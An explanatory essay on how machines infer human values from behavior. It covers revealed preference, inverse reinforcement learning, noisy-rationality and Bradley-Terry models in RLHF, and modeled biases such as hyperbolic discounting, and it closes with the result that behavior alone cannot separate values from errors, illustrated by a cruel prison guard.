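# Inferring human values from a behavioral record full of cruelty and error

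## How a machine infers what people want from what they do

Preference inference means working out what people value from what they do. Economists have practiced it since the 1930s, mostly to predict how shoppers, drivers or taxpayers will respond when prices and laws change. Researchers in artificial intelligence took it up around 2000 because they wanted machines to pursue human goals, and nobody could write those goals down in full. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that machines should be designed to aim only to satisfy human preferences, to start out uncertain what those preferences are, and to treat human behavior as the ultimate source of information about them.

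The record of human behavior contains errors, because people act against their own values through bias, ignorance and weakness of will. It also contains cruelty, much of which was no mistake, because the people responsible got what they wanted. A machine that learns from this record needs a way to tell values from mistakes, and its designers have to decide what it should do with cruel wants. Both tasks depend on assumptions that link behavior to values, the oldest of which comes from economics.

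### Choice as evidence of preference

Nineteenth-century economists largely agreed that people choose whatever brings them more pleasure. Their successors objected that nobody could measure pleasure, and in 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Preferences*, 2006). Economists call a preference defined this way a revealed preference. In the simplest version, X is at least as good as Y for a person if she picks X from some set of options that also contains Y. A shopper who buys apples when pears are on the next shelf at the same price reveals that she likes apples at least as much as pears.

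The rule comes with a consistency test. If she picks X when Y is available, she should never pick Y over X from another set that contains both. People fail this test for good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of Erna, a dinner guest who sees one apple left in the fruit basket and politely takes nothing. Had there been an orange as well, she would have taken the apple. If the options are described only by the fruit she takes, her choices contradict each other. The contradiction disappears once an observer describes taking the lone apple as "taking the last piece", but the observer has to know about table manners to do that and cannot get the description from Erna's choices.

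A deeper objection is that choices reflect beliefs as well as wants. A student who picks a degree course, for example, is acting on a guess about where it will lead. Most economists never accepted Samuelson's proposal in its radical form, but they kept the working premise that choice is evidence of preference, and machine learning researchers took it over from them.

### Reward function, policy and planner

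A commuter, for example, can cycle to work or take the bus. A dry bicycle ride is worth 3 to her, the bus 2 in any weather, and a ride in the rain 0. These numbers are her reward function, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how much she values it. Her policy is what she does in each situation. She cycles if the sky is clear at seven in the morning and otherwise takes the bus. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the word "planner" for whatever turns her reward function into her policy, including all her biases and limits. Her planner consists of looking out of the window and assuming the weather will hold. Some days it doesn't, and she rides in the rain, the outcome she values least.

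The planner p takes the reward function R and produces the policy π, written p(R) = π. An observer can see only π, and usually only a sample of it.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, such as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw in chess, and the program finds a good policy by trial and error. For tasks such as scrambling an egg, nobody knows what reward function to write. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, therefore posed the reverse problem of inferring the reward function from observed optimal behavior. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL.

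Ng and Russell assumed that the planner maximizes reward perfectly, which left the reward function as the only unknown. A candidate reward function then fits the data if no other policy would earn more under it. Far too many candidates pass this test, including one that gives zero to everything, since it makes every policy optimal. To choose among them, Ng and Russell added a heuristic of their own that was not derived from the behavior. They picked the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This turns the search into a linear program, which a computer can solve efficiently.

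The usual reason for inferring a reward function instead of copying what people do is that the function is a compact description that can guide action in situations absent from the data. Rawat and Rust (2026) give this reason in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods from economics and computer science. Their largest example comes from Google Maps, where engineers fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

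### Noisy rationality

Drivers do not always take their own best route. The margin method handles this badly because it requires the demonstrated behavior to be clearly better than every alternative. Brian Ziebart and colleagues replaced it in 2008 with maximum-entropy IRL. Their method totals features of the observed behavior, such as the miles, hills and turns in a driver's trips. Many policies would produce the same totals, so the method selects the one with the highest entropy, roughly the one that spreads its choices most evenly, because this adds no assumptions beyond what the totals require. Rawat and Rust report that the approach correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of the routes in a held-out sample of Pittsburgh taxi trips.

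The policy that comes out of this procedure always has the same form:

P(action) = exp(β × value of the action) ÷ the sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the later rewards it leads to, with later ones usually counting for less. The formula expresses noisy rationality, which means that people choose better options more often but make random slips. Researchers also call this Boltzmann rationality or softmax. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) describes it as the default model of stochastic choice in reinforcement learning. The number β sets how consistently a person's choices follow the values of the actions, and *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model* (2026) treats it as an index of decision consistency. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always taking the best option.

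Two modest assumptions are enough to produce the exponential. Pitis assumes that better actions are more probable and that the ratio between the probabilities of two actions depends only on the difference between their values. For any three actions a, b and c, the probability ratio of a to c equals the ratio of a to b multiplied by the ratio of b to c, while the differences in value add. An increasing function that turns sums into products has to be exponential, and β is its only free constant.

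Pitis offers this as a rule for how an artificial agent ought to choose. It has known failures as a description of people. For example, it doesn't fit Erna's choices, because the orange changes how often she chooses the apple over taking nothing. It can also fail when options are similar. If the commuter values the bus and the bicycle equally, the formula predicts that she cycles half the time. With a second bus, identical except for its color, it predicts that she cycles only a third of the time, although nothing about cycling has changed.

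Researchers also disagree about what the randomness represents. In the economists' version, as Rawat and Rust explain, the person chooses perfectly every time but responds to things the observer cannot see, such as a sore knee or a parcel to carry. An early Bayesian version of IRL instead treats departures from the best action as mistakes. Both versions use the same formula for the probabilities, so the observer can't use it to determine whether the commuter who takes the bus on a sunny day made a mistake or chose well for a hidden reason.

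A worked example shows what the formula can deliver. Someone chooses between A and B many times and picks A 73 percent of the time. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the sum, and taking logarithms leaves

ln(0.73 ÷ 0.27) = β × (value of A − value of B)

The left side is almost exactly 1, so A's value exceeds B's by 1/β. Doubling β from 1 to 2 halves the inferred gap from 1 to one half. An even split would mean no gap, and a rate of 88 percent would mean a gap of 2/β.

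Repeating the same choice gives a more precise estimate of how often the person picks each option. After 100 choices, the true rate could plausibly be about nine points above or below 73 percent, and after 10,000, less than one point. But no number of repetitions determines β, because a careful person with a mild preference and a careless person with a strong one can both choose the same option 73 percent of the time.

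### Random slips and systematic errors

In the equation above, if the person picks A more often than B, the logarithm is positive. Since β is also positive, the gap must be positive. Under noisy rationality, the option that a person chooses more often therefore always receives the higher value, even when choosing it more often is a mistake.

The formula handles slips well. Some of the 27 percent of choices that went to B may be moments of distraction, but they do not reverse the ranking. It does not correct for a systematic error, a deviation from one's own values that recurs in the same direction and so does not average out. Suppose the commuter cares most about arriving early, and cycling is in fact faster. Each morning she remembers the days when the bus came at once and forgets the long waits, so she takes the bus on 73 mornings out of 100. An observer who applies the formula will infer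 that she values the bus ride more than the bicycle ride by 1/β, and observing another thousand mornings would only make this wrong estimate more precise.

Assuming that the commuter is less rational, that is, lowering β, makes the error worse. Cutting β from 1 to one half doubles the inferred gap in favor of the bus, because a careless person must have a strong preference to choose the bus that often. The problem is misspecification, which means that the observer's model of the commuter does not match how she chooses. In practice, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, repeated suboptimal actions distort the inference.

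*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to using one fixed β, which treats all deviations as uniform noise. The paper's method lets β vary from one judgment to the next and lowers it where a bias seems likely, so a minority of trusted judgments can outweigh a majority of suspect ones. This requires a way to identify the suspect judgments. The method uses a separate language model, with a small set of labeled examples to correct its direction on particular biases, so the information that separates value from error comes from outside the choices.

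### The same formula in chatbot training

Companies that build chatbots rely on this model of choice whenever they train on human comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people look at two answers to the same question and mark the better one. Engineers then train a reward model, a network that predicts which answer people will prefer. They typically build it by replacing the final output layer of an existing language model with a part that produces a single score. The chatbot then learns to write answers that score well.

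To get from marks to scores, engineers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(first answer preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β × (score of first − score of second)))

This is noisy rationality with two options. Writing the earlier formula for two actions and dividing its numerator and denominator by the first action's exponential term gives the Bradley-Terry formula. Economists call it the binary logit model (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026). Many versions leave out β, which is the same as setting it to 1. In those versions, if raters prefer one answer to another 73 percent of the time, the fitted scores should differ by about 1.

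Systematic error also distorts reward models. If raters reliably prefer the worse of two answers because it sounds more confident, a reward model fitted to their choices gives the worse answer the higher score. Pooling raters' choices can also make disagreement look like inconsistency. If 73 raters always prefer the first answer and 27 always prefer the second, none of them has made a mistake, yet the formula yields the same gap in scores as for a single rater who picks the first answer 73% of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns that a score fitted to many raters is not a neutral "human preference", since it depends on who gave the ratings and how the developers combined them.

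### Two ordinary ambiguities

Even when the observer describes the planner correctly, the reward function is not always identifiable from behavior, meaning uniquely determined by the data given the assumptions. Researchers know how to handle two familiar sources of this ambiguity.

One thing behavior leaves open is the scale of the rewards. If we add 10 to all the commuter's numbers or multiply them all by 3, the best action in each situation stays the same. Armstrong and Mindermann don't consider this a problem, because rescaling doesn't change the order of her preferences. Under noisy rationality, multiplying the rewards does change how often she makes mistakes, but dividing β by the same factor cancels the change, so the data determine only the product of β and the rewards. The remedy is a convention. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the pairwise data used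 to train reward models for chatbots identify only differences in reward. Engineers therefore impose a normalization or use the scores only to compare answers. The convention is harmless for one person, but not when a machine has to weigh one person's gain against another's loss, since each scale was set separately.

The other ambiguity arises when the observer has seen too few environments. If the commuter's bus stops outside a bakery and she buys a roll there every morning, she may like the bus or she may like the rolls. Her behavior on this route fits both explanations, which predict different behavior only if the bus company moves the stop.

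The mathematical form of the problem goes by the name of reward shaping. Attach an arbitrary bonus h to every situation s, and replace the reward r with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (average h of the situations that action a leads to) − h(s)

where γ is the discount on future rewards. The person collects a bonus on entering each situation and pays it back on leaving. The bonuses cancel over time, so r and r′ produce identical behavior. They cancel only as long as actions lead where they used to, because r′ has the old destinations built into it. In a changed environment the two reward functions can recommend different actions. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car whose designers learned its rewards from city traffic: it may drive well in the city and fail on rural roads.

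Watching the same person in two environments is enough to fix the reward function up to a constant, provided the environments differ sufficiently in where actions lead. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learning program choose the environments. The program tries each available one in turn until its estimate is reliable, then requests demonstrations wherever they would add the most information. In their experiments, this took up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives for equally good results. Economists often cannot change the environment, so they assume they know the reward of one action in each situation. In a study of people who read serialized fiction, for example, the researchers set the value of quitting at zero and measured everything else against it. Rawat and Rust stress that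 if such an assumption is wrong, the model can still fit the observed behavior perfectly while its rewards are false.

These remedies all assume that the planner is known. The main guarantees of Villin and colleagues hold for a demonstrator who follows the assumed choice rule with a known β, and their extension to other demonstrators adds an error that grows with the demonstrator's suboptimality. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that when the planner is also unknown, even a complete record of a person's policy does not determine her reward function. There is less work on this harder problem. Rawat and Rust observe that a chess program that beats every human is fair evidence that humans are not perfect optimizers, yet they find relatively little research on inferring the rewards of imperfect optimizers.

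### Error, ignorance and cruelty

An observer who infers the commuter's values directly from her behavior can be wrong for different reasons. The commuter may misjudge the bus every morning despite having all the facts she needs, or fail to get up in time for the ride she had planned. These are errors, because the way she decides makes her behavior depart from her values. She may also take the bus because she doesn't know about a new cycle path that would suit her better. In that case her reasoning is sound but her information is incomplete, so the observer needs to model what she knows.

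Now suppose she takes the bus because a former classmate rides it and she enjoys humiliating him. She knows the timetable, has thought it over, and gets exactly what she wants from the ride. Her cruelty is not an error, and her behavior reflects her values. A method that corrected every bias and filled every gap in her knowledge would therefore recover the cruelty more accurately than a cruder method would.

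Philosophers who define a person's welfare by her preferences face the same division. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists misinformed, self-defeating and malevolent preferences among the difficulties for such views, and describes two common repairs. One is to refine preferences by asking what the person would want if she were fully informed, calm and free of mistakes in reasoning. This deals with error and ignorance, but the commuter could meet all of these conditions and still want to humiliate her classmate. The other is to filter out some preferences, which requires deciding which ones to exclude and justifying the choice. Russell counts the preferences of evil individuals among the open problems for machines that learn what people want.

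## A diner who gives in to temptation: correcting for a known bias

An observer who assumes noisy rationality will conclude that a daily smoker values smoking, even if she regrets each cigarette and wishes she could quit. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman start from this example in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016). They write the error into the planner as a formula and then infer the person's values and errors together, an approach they first circulated in 2015.

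The main example is a diner, Alice, who walks across a small grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut chain. She takes the shortest route to the cafe, passes one of the doughnut shops, turns in and eats there. Her walk makes little sense whichever food she prefers, because the other doughnut shop was closer to her starting point, and she would have kept walking if she wanted the cafe.

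### Hyperbolic discounting

To explain the walk, Evans and colleagues use hyperbolic discounting, a psychological model of how people value delayed rewards. A person multiplies the value of a reward that is d days away by

1 ÷ (1 + kd)

where k sets how steeply value falls with delay. With k = 1, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 110 ÷ 2 = 55, so she takes the $100. Put both payments thirty days further off and the order changes: $100 in 30 days is worth 100 ÷ 31 ≈ 3.23, and $110 in 31 days is worth 110 ÷ 32 ≈ 3.44. She now prefers to wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day comes she faces the original choice again and takes the $100. The switch happens when the smaller payment is nine days away, at which point both are worth exactly 10.

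Most work on IRL instead assumes exponential discounting, where each day of delay multiplies value by the same fraction. Thirty extra days then shrink the value of both payments by the same factor, so the person's preference between them never changes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, cite a 1955 result that only exponential discounting has this property. Under any other discount curve, a person can make a plan and then abandon it without learning anything new.

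### Naive and sophisticated diners

The diner's choices depend on both the curve and how she expects to behave later. A naive diner assumes she will keep weighing the options as she does now. A sophisticated diner correctly predicts her later choices, including those she will regret.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose k = 1, delay is measured in steps, a doughnut is worth 10, and the cafe meal is worth 24. The nearer doughnut shop is two steps from the start, in a different direction from the cafe. The other shop is three steps from the start on the road to the cafe, which is two steps further on.

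| Where the diner stands | Best doughnut available | Cafe meal |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3 | 24 ÷ 6 = 4 |
| One step before the second doughnut shop | 10 ÷ 2 = 5 | 24 ÷ 4 = 6 |
| At its door | 10 | 24 ÷ 3 = 8 |

Alice is naive. She sets out for the cafe, still prefers it one step before the shop, and changes her mind at the door. Beth has the same preferences but is sophisticated, so she knows that she would buy a doughnut if she took the direct road. If a detour adds one step and avoids the shop, the cafe is worth 24 ÷ 7 ≈ 3.4 to her at the start, slightly more than the nearer doughnut, so she takes the detour. Without a detour, she would go straight to the nearer doughnut shop. She could take the direct road to the cafe, knowing that she would walk past the door, only if the meal were worth more than 30.

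In the formal model, the expected utility of an action a in situation s at delay d is

EU(a; s, d) = U(s, a) ÷ (1 + kd) + average of EU(a′; s′, d + 1)

where U is the undiscounted utility, s′ is the next situation and a′ the next action. The two types differ in one place. The naive diner predicts a′ as if she would still be judging it from a distance, at delay d + 1. The sophisticated diner predicts it at delay 0, which is how she will in fact judge it when she gets there. Both then choose by noisy rationality, with a parameter α that does the job of β.

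### Inferring preferences, beliefs and biases together

The observer sees the diner's walk and has to infer what led to it. Evans and colleagues describe each possible diner by five properties: her beliefs about the world, such as which shops are open; the utilities she assigns to the restaurants; her type, which is naive, sophisticated or free of discounting; her discount rate k; and her noise α. Each restaurant has one utility on arrival and another a step later, so the model can represent food that is most tempting at close range.

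The inference follows Bayes' rule:

P(diner | walk) ∝ P(walk | diner) × P(diner)

The last term is the prior, the probability of each kind of diner before the observer has seen anything. Evans and colleagues spread it evenly over a bounded range for each of the five components. The middle term is the likelihood. For each candidate diner, the program computes the probability that she would take each step of the observed walk and multiplies these probabilities together. It then multiplies prior by likelihood for every combination of component values on a grid and rescales the results to sum to 1, which gives the posterior.

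The inference yields a joint distribution in which the observer's beliefs about one component should depend on the others. On the invented street, ignoring noise, a naive diner with k = 1 makes Alice's walk only if the cafe meal is worth between 20 and 30. Below 20 she goes directly to the nearer doughnut shop, and above 30 she resists. With k = 0.5, the range is 17.5 to 20. The walk therefore supports certain pairings of utility and discount rate but doesn't determine either value. Evans and colleagues get the same pattern from their full model, which implies that Alice is either extremely noisy or naive. If she is naive, she values the cafe more than the doughnut, but not by enough to walk past the doughnut shop.

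An observer can correct for false beliefs in the same way. Suppose the noodle shop is closed and the observer does not know whether Beth knew. She may have taken the long route to get noodles, then settled for the cafe. If she firmly believed the shop was open, her walk is most probable when she values noodles highly, but if she did not believe it was open, the walk is no evidence of how much she likes them. An observer who assumed Beth knew everything could conclude that she resisted a temptation she never felt.

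This works because the observer knows which shops are really open. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who sees a person's choices but not their outcomes. The person keeps trying several options and learns which ones succeed. Suppose an option succeeds 40 percent of the time, and the person mistakes half of its failures for successes. She then behaves exactly like someone with accurate perception whose option succeeds 70 percent of the time, and the observer can't tell the two apart from any number of choices.

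Intervening can help an observer identify some biases. In confirmation bias, for example, a person discounts bad news more heavily the more confident she is. To test for this, the observer can make her favorite option fail many times in a row. Someone who perceives the failures accurately gives the option up, while the biased person tends to stay with it. Biechy and colleagues show that the same test can fail when a person misperceives outcomes at a fixed rate. In Beth's case, the observer could tell her that the noodle shop is closed and watch which way she goes next time.

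### Two doughnuts and one cafe meal

The example that best shows what the method adds follows the same diner on three trips. She eats at the doughnut chain twice and at the cafe once, taking Beth's detour on the cafe trip. A model without time inconsistency infers that she prefers doughnuts and has to treat the cafe trip as a random slip. The model of Evans and colleagues gives a 0.59 probability that she prefers the cafe.

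The detour explains the difference. It makes sense for someone avoiding temptation but is odd for almost anybody else, while the two doughnut meals are compatible with a diner who prefers the cafe and sometimes gives in. The main rival explanation is noise, and when Evans and colleagues make high noise less probable in the prior, the figure rises above 0.59.

This conclusion is still weak, since it leaves a 41 percent chance that the diner does not prefer the cafe. A machine ordering lunch for her would have little reason to overrule the simple count of her meals. But the example shows that an observer with a model of temptation can notice after only three trips that the count may be misleading.

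### Comparing the model with human judges

Evans and colleagues checked these inferences against ordinary people's judgments, assuming that people are good at working out one another's preferences in simple, familiar situations. In the first experiment, 120 people saw two trips on which the diner went efficiently to the cafe, followed by either Alice's walk or Beth's. They knew that the diner had accurate information, and they rated the plausibility of several explanations from 1 to 3. They gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for Alice's walk and to avoiding temptation for Beth's, ahead of explanations such as a wish for variety or a liking for long walks.

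In the second experiment, Evans and colleagues removed these hints. The participants, 31 for Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's, saw no earlier trips, weren't told that the diner knew which shops were open, and wrote explanations in their own words. The same three kinds of explanation scored highest among people and in the model. Temptation ranked below false beliefs and plain preferences, such as liking the second doughnut shop better than the first. The model ranks it lower because temptation produces these walks only within a narrow range of utilities, such as 20 to 30 in the example above.

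In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three trips, and 27 of them (54 percent) inferred that the diner preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues describe this as a majority and compare it with the model's 59 percent. But a result like this could easily happen by chance if people were evenly divided. The two percentages also measure different things, since the 54 percent is the share of people who gave that answer and the 59 percent is the model's degree of confidence.

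These results are decent evidence that the model explains behavior roughly as people do. They cannot show that the model or people are right about the diner, because the diner is fictional and has no real preferences to check the answer against.

People's judgments about what someone values also depend on their own morals. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) describes an earlier study in which some participants read about a man who believes in racial equality but sometimes acts on an urge to discriminate, while others read about a man who believes in discrimination but sometimes acts on an urge toward equality. Each man wishes he could get rid of his urge. Participants tended to say that the man with the urge to discriminate did not value discrimination, but that the man with the urge toward equality did value equality.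 In other research, people were less inclined to call an act weakness of will if they approved of the desire behind it. Newman and colleagues attribute these patterns to a belief that everyone has a morally good true self.

Judges who regard vegetables as virtuous and doughnuts as a lapse might therefore pick the cafe as the diner's real preference for reasons that have nothing to do with her. A good check would be to show people a diner who sets out for doughnuts and gives in to a salad on the way. Evans and colleagues did not run that version, though they list finding an alternative to human judgment as a priority for further work.

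### A list of biases written by hand

The method works on these examples because Evans and colleagues put the relevant errors on the list of possibilities. If the diner wanted variety or enjoyed the longer walk, none of the five components would represent that, and the model would attribute her behavior to something else. A wrong list can seriously distort the inferred values. It is also hard to see how anyone could complete the list, because people use the word "bias" for mathematically very different kinds of object, as *What are biases anyway* points out. These include discount curves, which change the weight on future rewards, and false beliefs, which change what a person thinks her options are.

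Later researchers have kept the approach but changed which flaws they model. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to chatbots, modeling discounting, limited planning, inconsistent selection, repeating earlier actions and occasional lapses. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to 52 people who crossed a simulated street and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated highway. Its method infers both a reward function and how far ahead a person looks in each situation. On episodes kept out of the training data, it predicted 64.7 percent of the pedestrians' actions and 71.8 percent of the drivers', compared with 54.9 and 62.9 percent for a standard method.

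Kim and colleagues inferred rewards consistent with those from the standard method, so the improvement seems to concern how people plan more than what they value. Better prediction would not prove the rewards right. Steinhardt and Evans mention this general caution in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research.

Even a correct list may not be enough to determine what the diner values. Suppose a diner with k = 1 has to choose between a doughnut that gives her 7 at once and a salad. The salad may give her 10 one step later, or it may give her 5 at once. Since she halves whatever comes a step later, the salad is worth 5 to her in both cases, and she chooses the same way. Without discounting, the salad is worth more than the doughnut in the first case, by 10 to 7, and less in the second, by 5 to 7. Even if we watch her decide from further away, suitable rewards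 or penalties on the earlier steps can make the two cases match again.

Skalse and Abate prove that, in nearly every environment where episodes have a limited length, an observer generally cannot work out which policy would be best for a hyperbolic discounter without the bias, even with unlimited data on her behavior and full knowledge of how she discounts. Evans and colleagues limit the problem by assuming that the diner assigns utilities to restaurants and not to stretches of the walk. The assumption is reasonable for someone choosing where to eat, but they did not infer it from her behavior.

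### The case for the doughnut

Evans and colleagues treat U, the utility before discounting, as what the diner really wants. On the invented street, U is 24 for the cafe and 10 for the doughnut. With discounting, the cafe is worth only 8 at the shop door, while the doughnut is still worth 10. Both comparisons belong to the same model and predict the same walk, so observing the walk cannot settle which one reflects what the diner wants. As *Model of human (ir)rationality*, a post about value learning, puts it, "it's our definition which determines what's a bias". Choosing U is therefore a normative assumption, meaning an assumption about what is rational or valuable that observation alone cannot supply.

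The choice has practical consequences once a machine acts on it. In slides for a talk on their paper, Evans and colleagues write that the method, if successful, could help people overcome their biases. For Alice, that would presumably mean taking a route that avoids the doughnut shop.

On the opposing reading, Alice wants the doughnut. She knows what doughnuts taste like and that the cafe is two steps away, and she chooses the doughnut. Her plan to eat at the cafe was then a mistaken forecast of what she would feel like eating. Economists often model such conflicts as a game between a person's selves at different times, as *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) does. That model gives no reason to favor the earlier self's plan over the later self's choice.

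In *Dynamic Inconsistency in Food Choice* (2020), Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger gave 389 grocery customers in low-income parts of Chicago and Los Angeles a version of the diner's choice. The customers ordered food for delivery a week later. On delivery day, the delivery person unexpectedly offered to let them swap up to four items for others from the original list, and 46 percent swapped at least one. Their new baskets contained fewer fruits and vegetables and more calories. Economists usually favor the advance order and count the swap as a mistake, a practice Sadoff and colleagues call "simply tradition".

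Sadoff and colleagues therefore calculated the effect on welfare both ways. For the typical customer who swapped, the swap lowered her utility by about 5 percent according to the preferences in her advance order, and raised it by about as much according to her preferences at the door. To break the tie, they estimated a third set of preferences using only the foods a customer had treated the same way both times. By that measure, half of those who swapped made themselves worse off. A rule that held everyone to the advance order would correct some customers and harm others. A rule aimed only at customers whose swaps made them worse off by the third measure would affect about 20 percent of people, and leave between 0.2 and 7 percent worse off, depending on whether advance or immediate preferences are the standard.

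Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that there is always a hidden preference to recover. In their example, Joe goes to a cafeteria and takes either cake or fruit, whichever is displayed more prominently. They imagine giving him perfect information, attention, intelligence and self-control. He would then know exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much more he would enjoy the cake, but he still might not know how to weigh health against enjoyment. He could still feel drawn to whichever is more prominent, and taking it would not be a reasoning error. Correcting all of Joe's errors may therefore not reveal a settled preference.

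The argument applies less directly to the diner, because her switch follows a regular pattern over time that she could learn to predict. But it undermines the idea that self-control would reveal what she wants. Self-control would let her carry out a plan, but she would still have to decide which plan to make. Infante and colleagues accept that a professional who has to decide on someone's behalf may reconcile inconsistent choices in a workable model, provided nobody mistakes the model for a discovery about the person. The diner's 24 and 10 could be used on the same condition.

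Beth's walk is harder to reconcile with the doughnut reading than Alice's. Beth walks farther to avoid passing the doughnut shop, which suggests that she sides with her plan, at least when she sets out. Alice gives no such sign. Sadoff and colleagues gave their customers a similar option in later weeks. Before the delivery came, customers could give up the right to swap. Of those who had kept to their first order, 60 percent accepted, compared with 44 percent of those who had swapped. So the customers whose choices conflicted were less likely to give an observer this kind of evidence of which choice they stood by.

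## A person whose every action is known: why behavior alone does not fix values

Evans and colleagues had to tell their program in advance which errors a diner might make. Armstrong and Mindermann show that no amount of data on behavior is enough for a program to learn both the errors and the values. In their setup, the observer knows the person's complete policy and how every action changes the world, so the observer can already predict each action and would learn nothing by watching longer.

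Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, posed nearly the same problem in a 2015 essay. He gave the observer unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and asked for any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano called this the "easy goal inference problem" because it removes the practical obstacles, and he judged it far from solved. The table would include everything the person would say if asked about his values. But those answers are also actions, and the observer still has to work out whether they are honest and whether he understands his own values.

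Suppose a prison guard is in charge of one prisoner. On nine nights out of ten the two men are alone, and the guard strikes the prisoner. On the tenth night an inspector watches, and the guard shares his bread with him. The guard could do either on any night. The observer knows all this for certain and wants to know what the guard values.

### Any values can produce any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem has two parts:

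- For every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π.
- For every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, some reward function R satisfies p(R) = π.

A planner that outputs π for every reward function outputs π for R, which proves the first part. The second part is true by definition.

In the guard's case, this planner is the fixed rule "strike when alone, share bread when watched". If he follows that rule, he would act the same way whether he loved the prisoner, hated him or cared only about football. Complete knowledge of his behavior therefore rules out planners that could never produce that behavior, but it doesn't rule out any reward function.

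Observing the guard in new environments does not help, though it did help with the commuter and the bakery beside her bus stop. If the prison service transfers him, the observer sees what he does in the new prison, but the theorem applies to that behavior too.

### A cruel guard, a kind guard and a guard who wants nothing

More natural models of a person than the fixed rule fit the guard equally well. Suppose he is cruel. His reward function R gives 1 for a blow and −1 for sharing bread, and his planner p looks ahead and picks the plan with the most total reward. If he struck the prisoner in front of the inspector, he would gain 1 but lose his job. If he shares the bread, he loses 1 but can gain 9 from blows over the next nine nights, a net gain of 8. So he shares bread when watched and strikes the prisoner when no one is watching.

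Now reverse all the signs. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by

(−p)(R) = p(−R)

so −p treats whatever the person values as something to avoid. It follows that (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, and the pair (−p, −R) fits the guard too. This guard is kind. He values sharing bread at 1 and a blow at −1, and he reliably does the opposite of what he values. Even the bread on inspection nights works against him, because it keeps him in a job where he will strike the prisoner again.

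A defense lawyer would prefer a different account, in which the man has the same kind values but loses his temper when nobody is there to restrain him. In this account, his planner produces good choices on inspection nights and bad ones on other nights.

Armstrong and Mindermann also construct three pairs directly from the policy, which they call degenerate. The first, (p_π, 0), combines the fixed rule with a reward function that gives zero to everything. The second, (p_g, R_π), uses a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to anything else. The planner p_g is greedy, meaning it takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so it always picks what the person does. The third, (−p_g, −R_π), reverses both signs of the second.

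| Pair | What the guard values | How he acts on it | What a machine serving those values would aim for |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p, R) | Blows | Plans well | More blows |
| (−p, −R) | Sharing bread | Does the opposite | Bread every night |
| Lost temper, −R | Sharing bread | Loses control when alone | Bread every night |
| (p_π, 0) | Nothing | Follows a fixed rule | Nothing in particular |
| (p_g, R_π) | Doing exactly what he does | Never errs | The same routine forever |
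| (−p_g, −R_π) | Doing anything else | Always errs | Bread when alone, blows when watched |

In the first row the guard wants to strike the blows, and in the second and third the blows are mistakes. So even an observer who knows everything he does cannot tell from his behavior whether he is cruel or in error.

The degenerate reward functions remain even if the observer assumes that the guard chooses sensibly. Suppose that when he is alone at night he strikes only 90 percent of the time and gives bread the other 10 percent, and that the observer models him as noisily rational with β = 1. Rawat and Rust point out that the observer can always set the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability, which is −0.11 for a blow and −2.30 for bread. The noisy-rationality formula then gives exactly 90 and 10 percent. Future rewards don't affect the fit, since every situation has a value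 of ln(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.

### How badly a machine can do

This ambiguity exposes a machine to regret, which is the value it loses by following its own policy instead of the best one, as measured by the person's true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound that Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) for machines that receive a falsified reward signal. For any policy the machine follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible across all policies and reward functions.

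The proof pairs each reward function R with its mirror image −R. A policy that earns v under R earns −v under −R. Choose the R with the widest gap between the best achievable total, M, and the worst, m. That gap, M − m, is the largest possible regret. If the machine's policy earns v under R, its regret is

- M − v if the true reward function is R
- v − m if the true reward function is −R, since the best achievable total is then −m

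The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. By the first theorem, the person's behavior is consistent with both R and −R.

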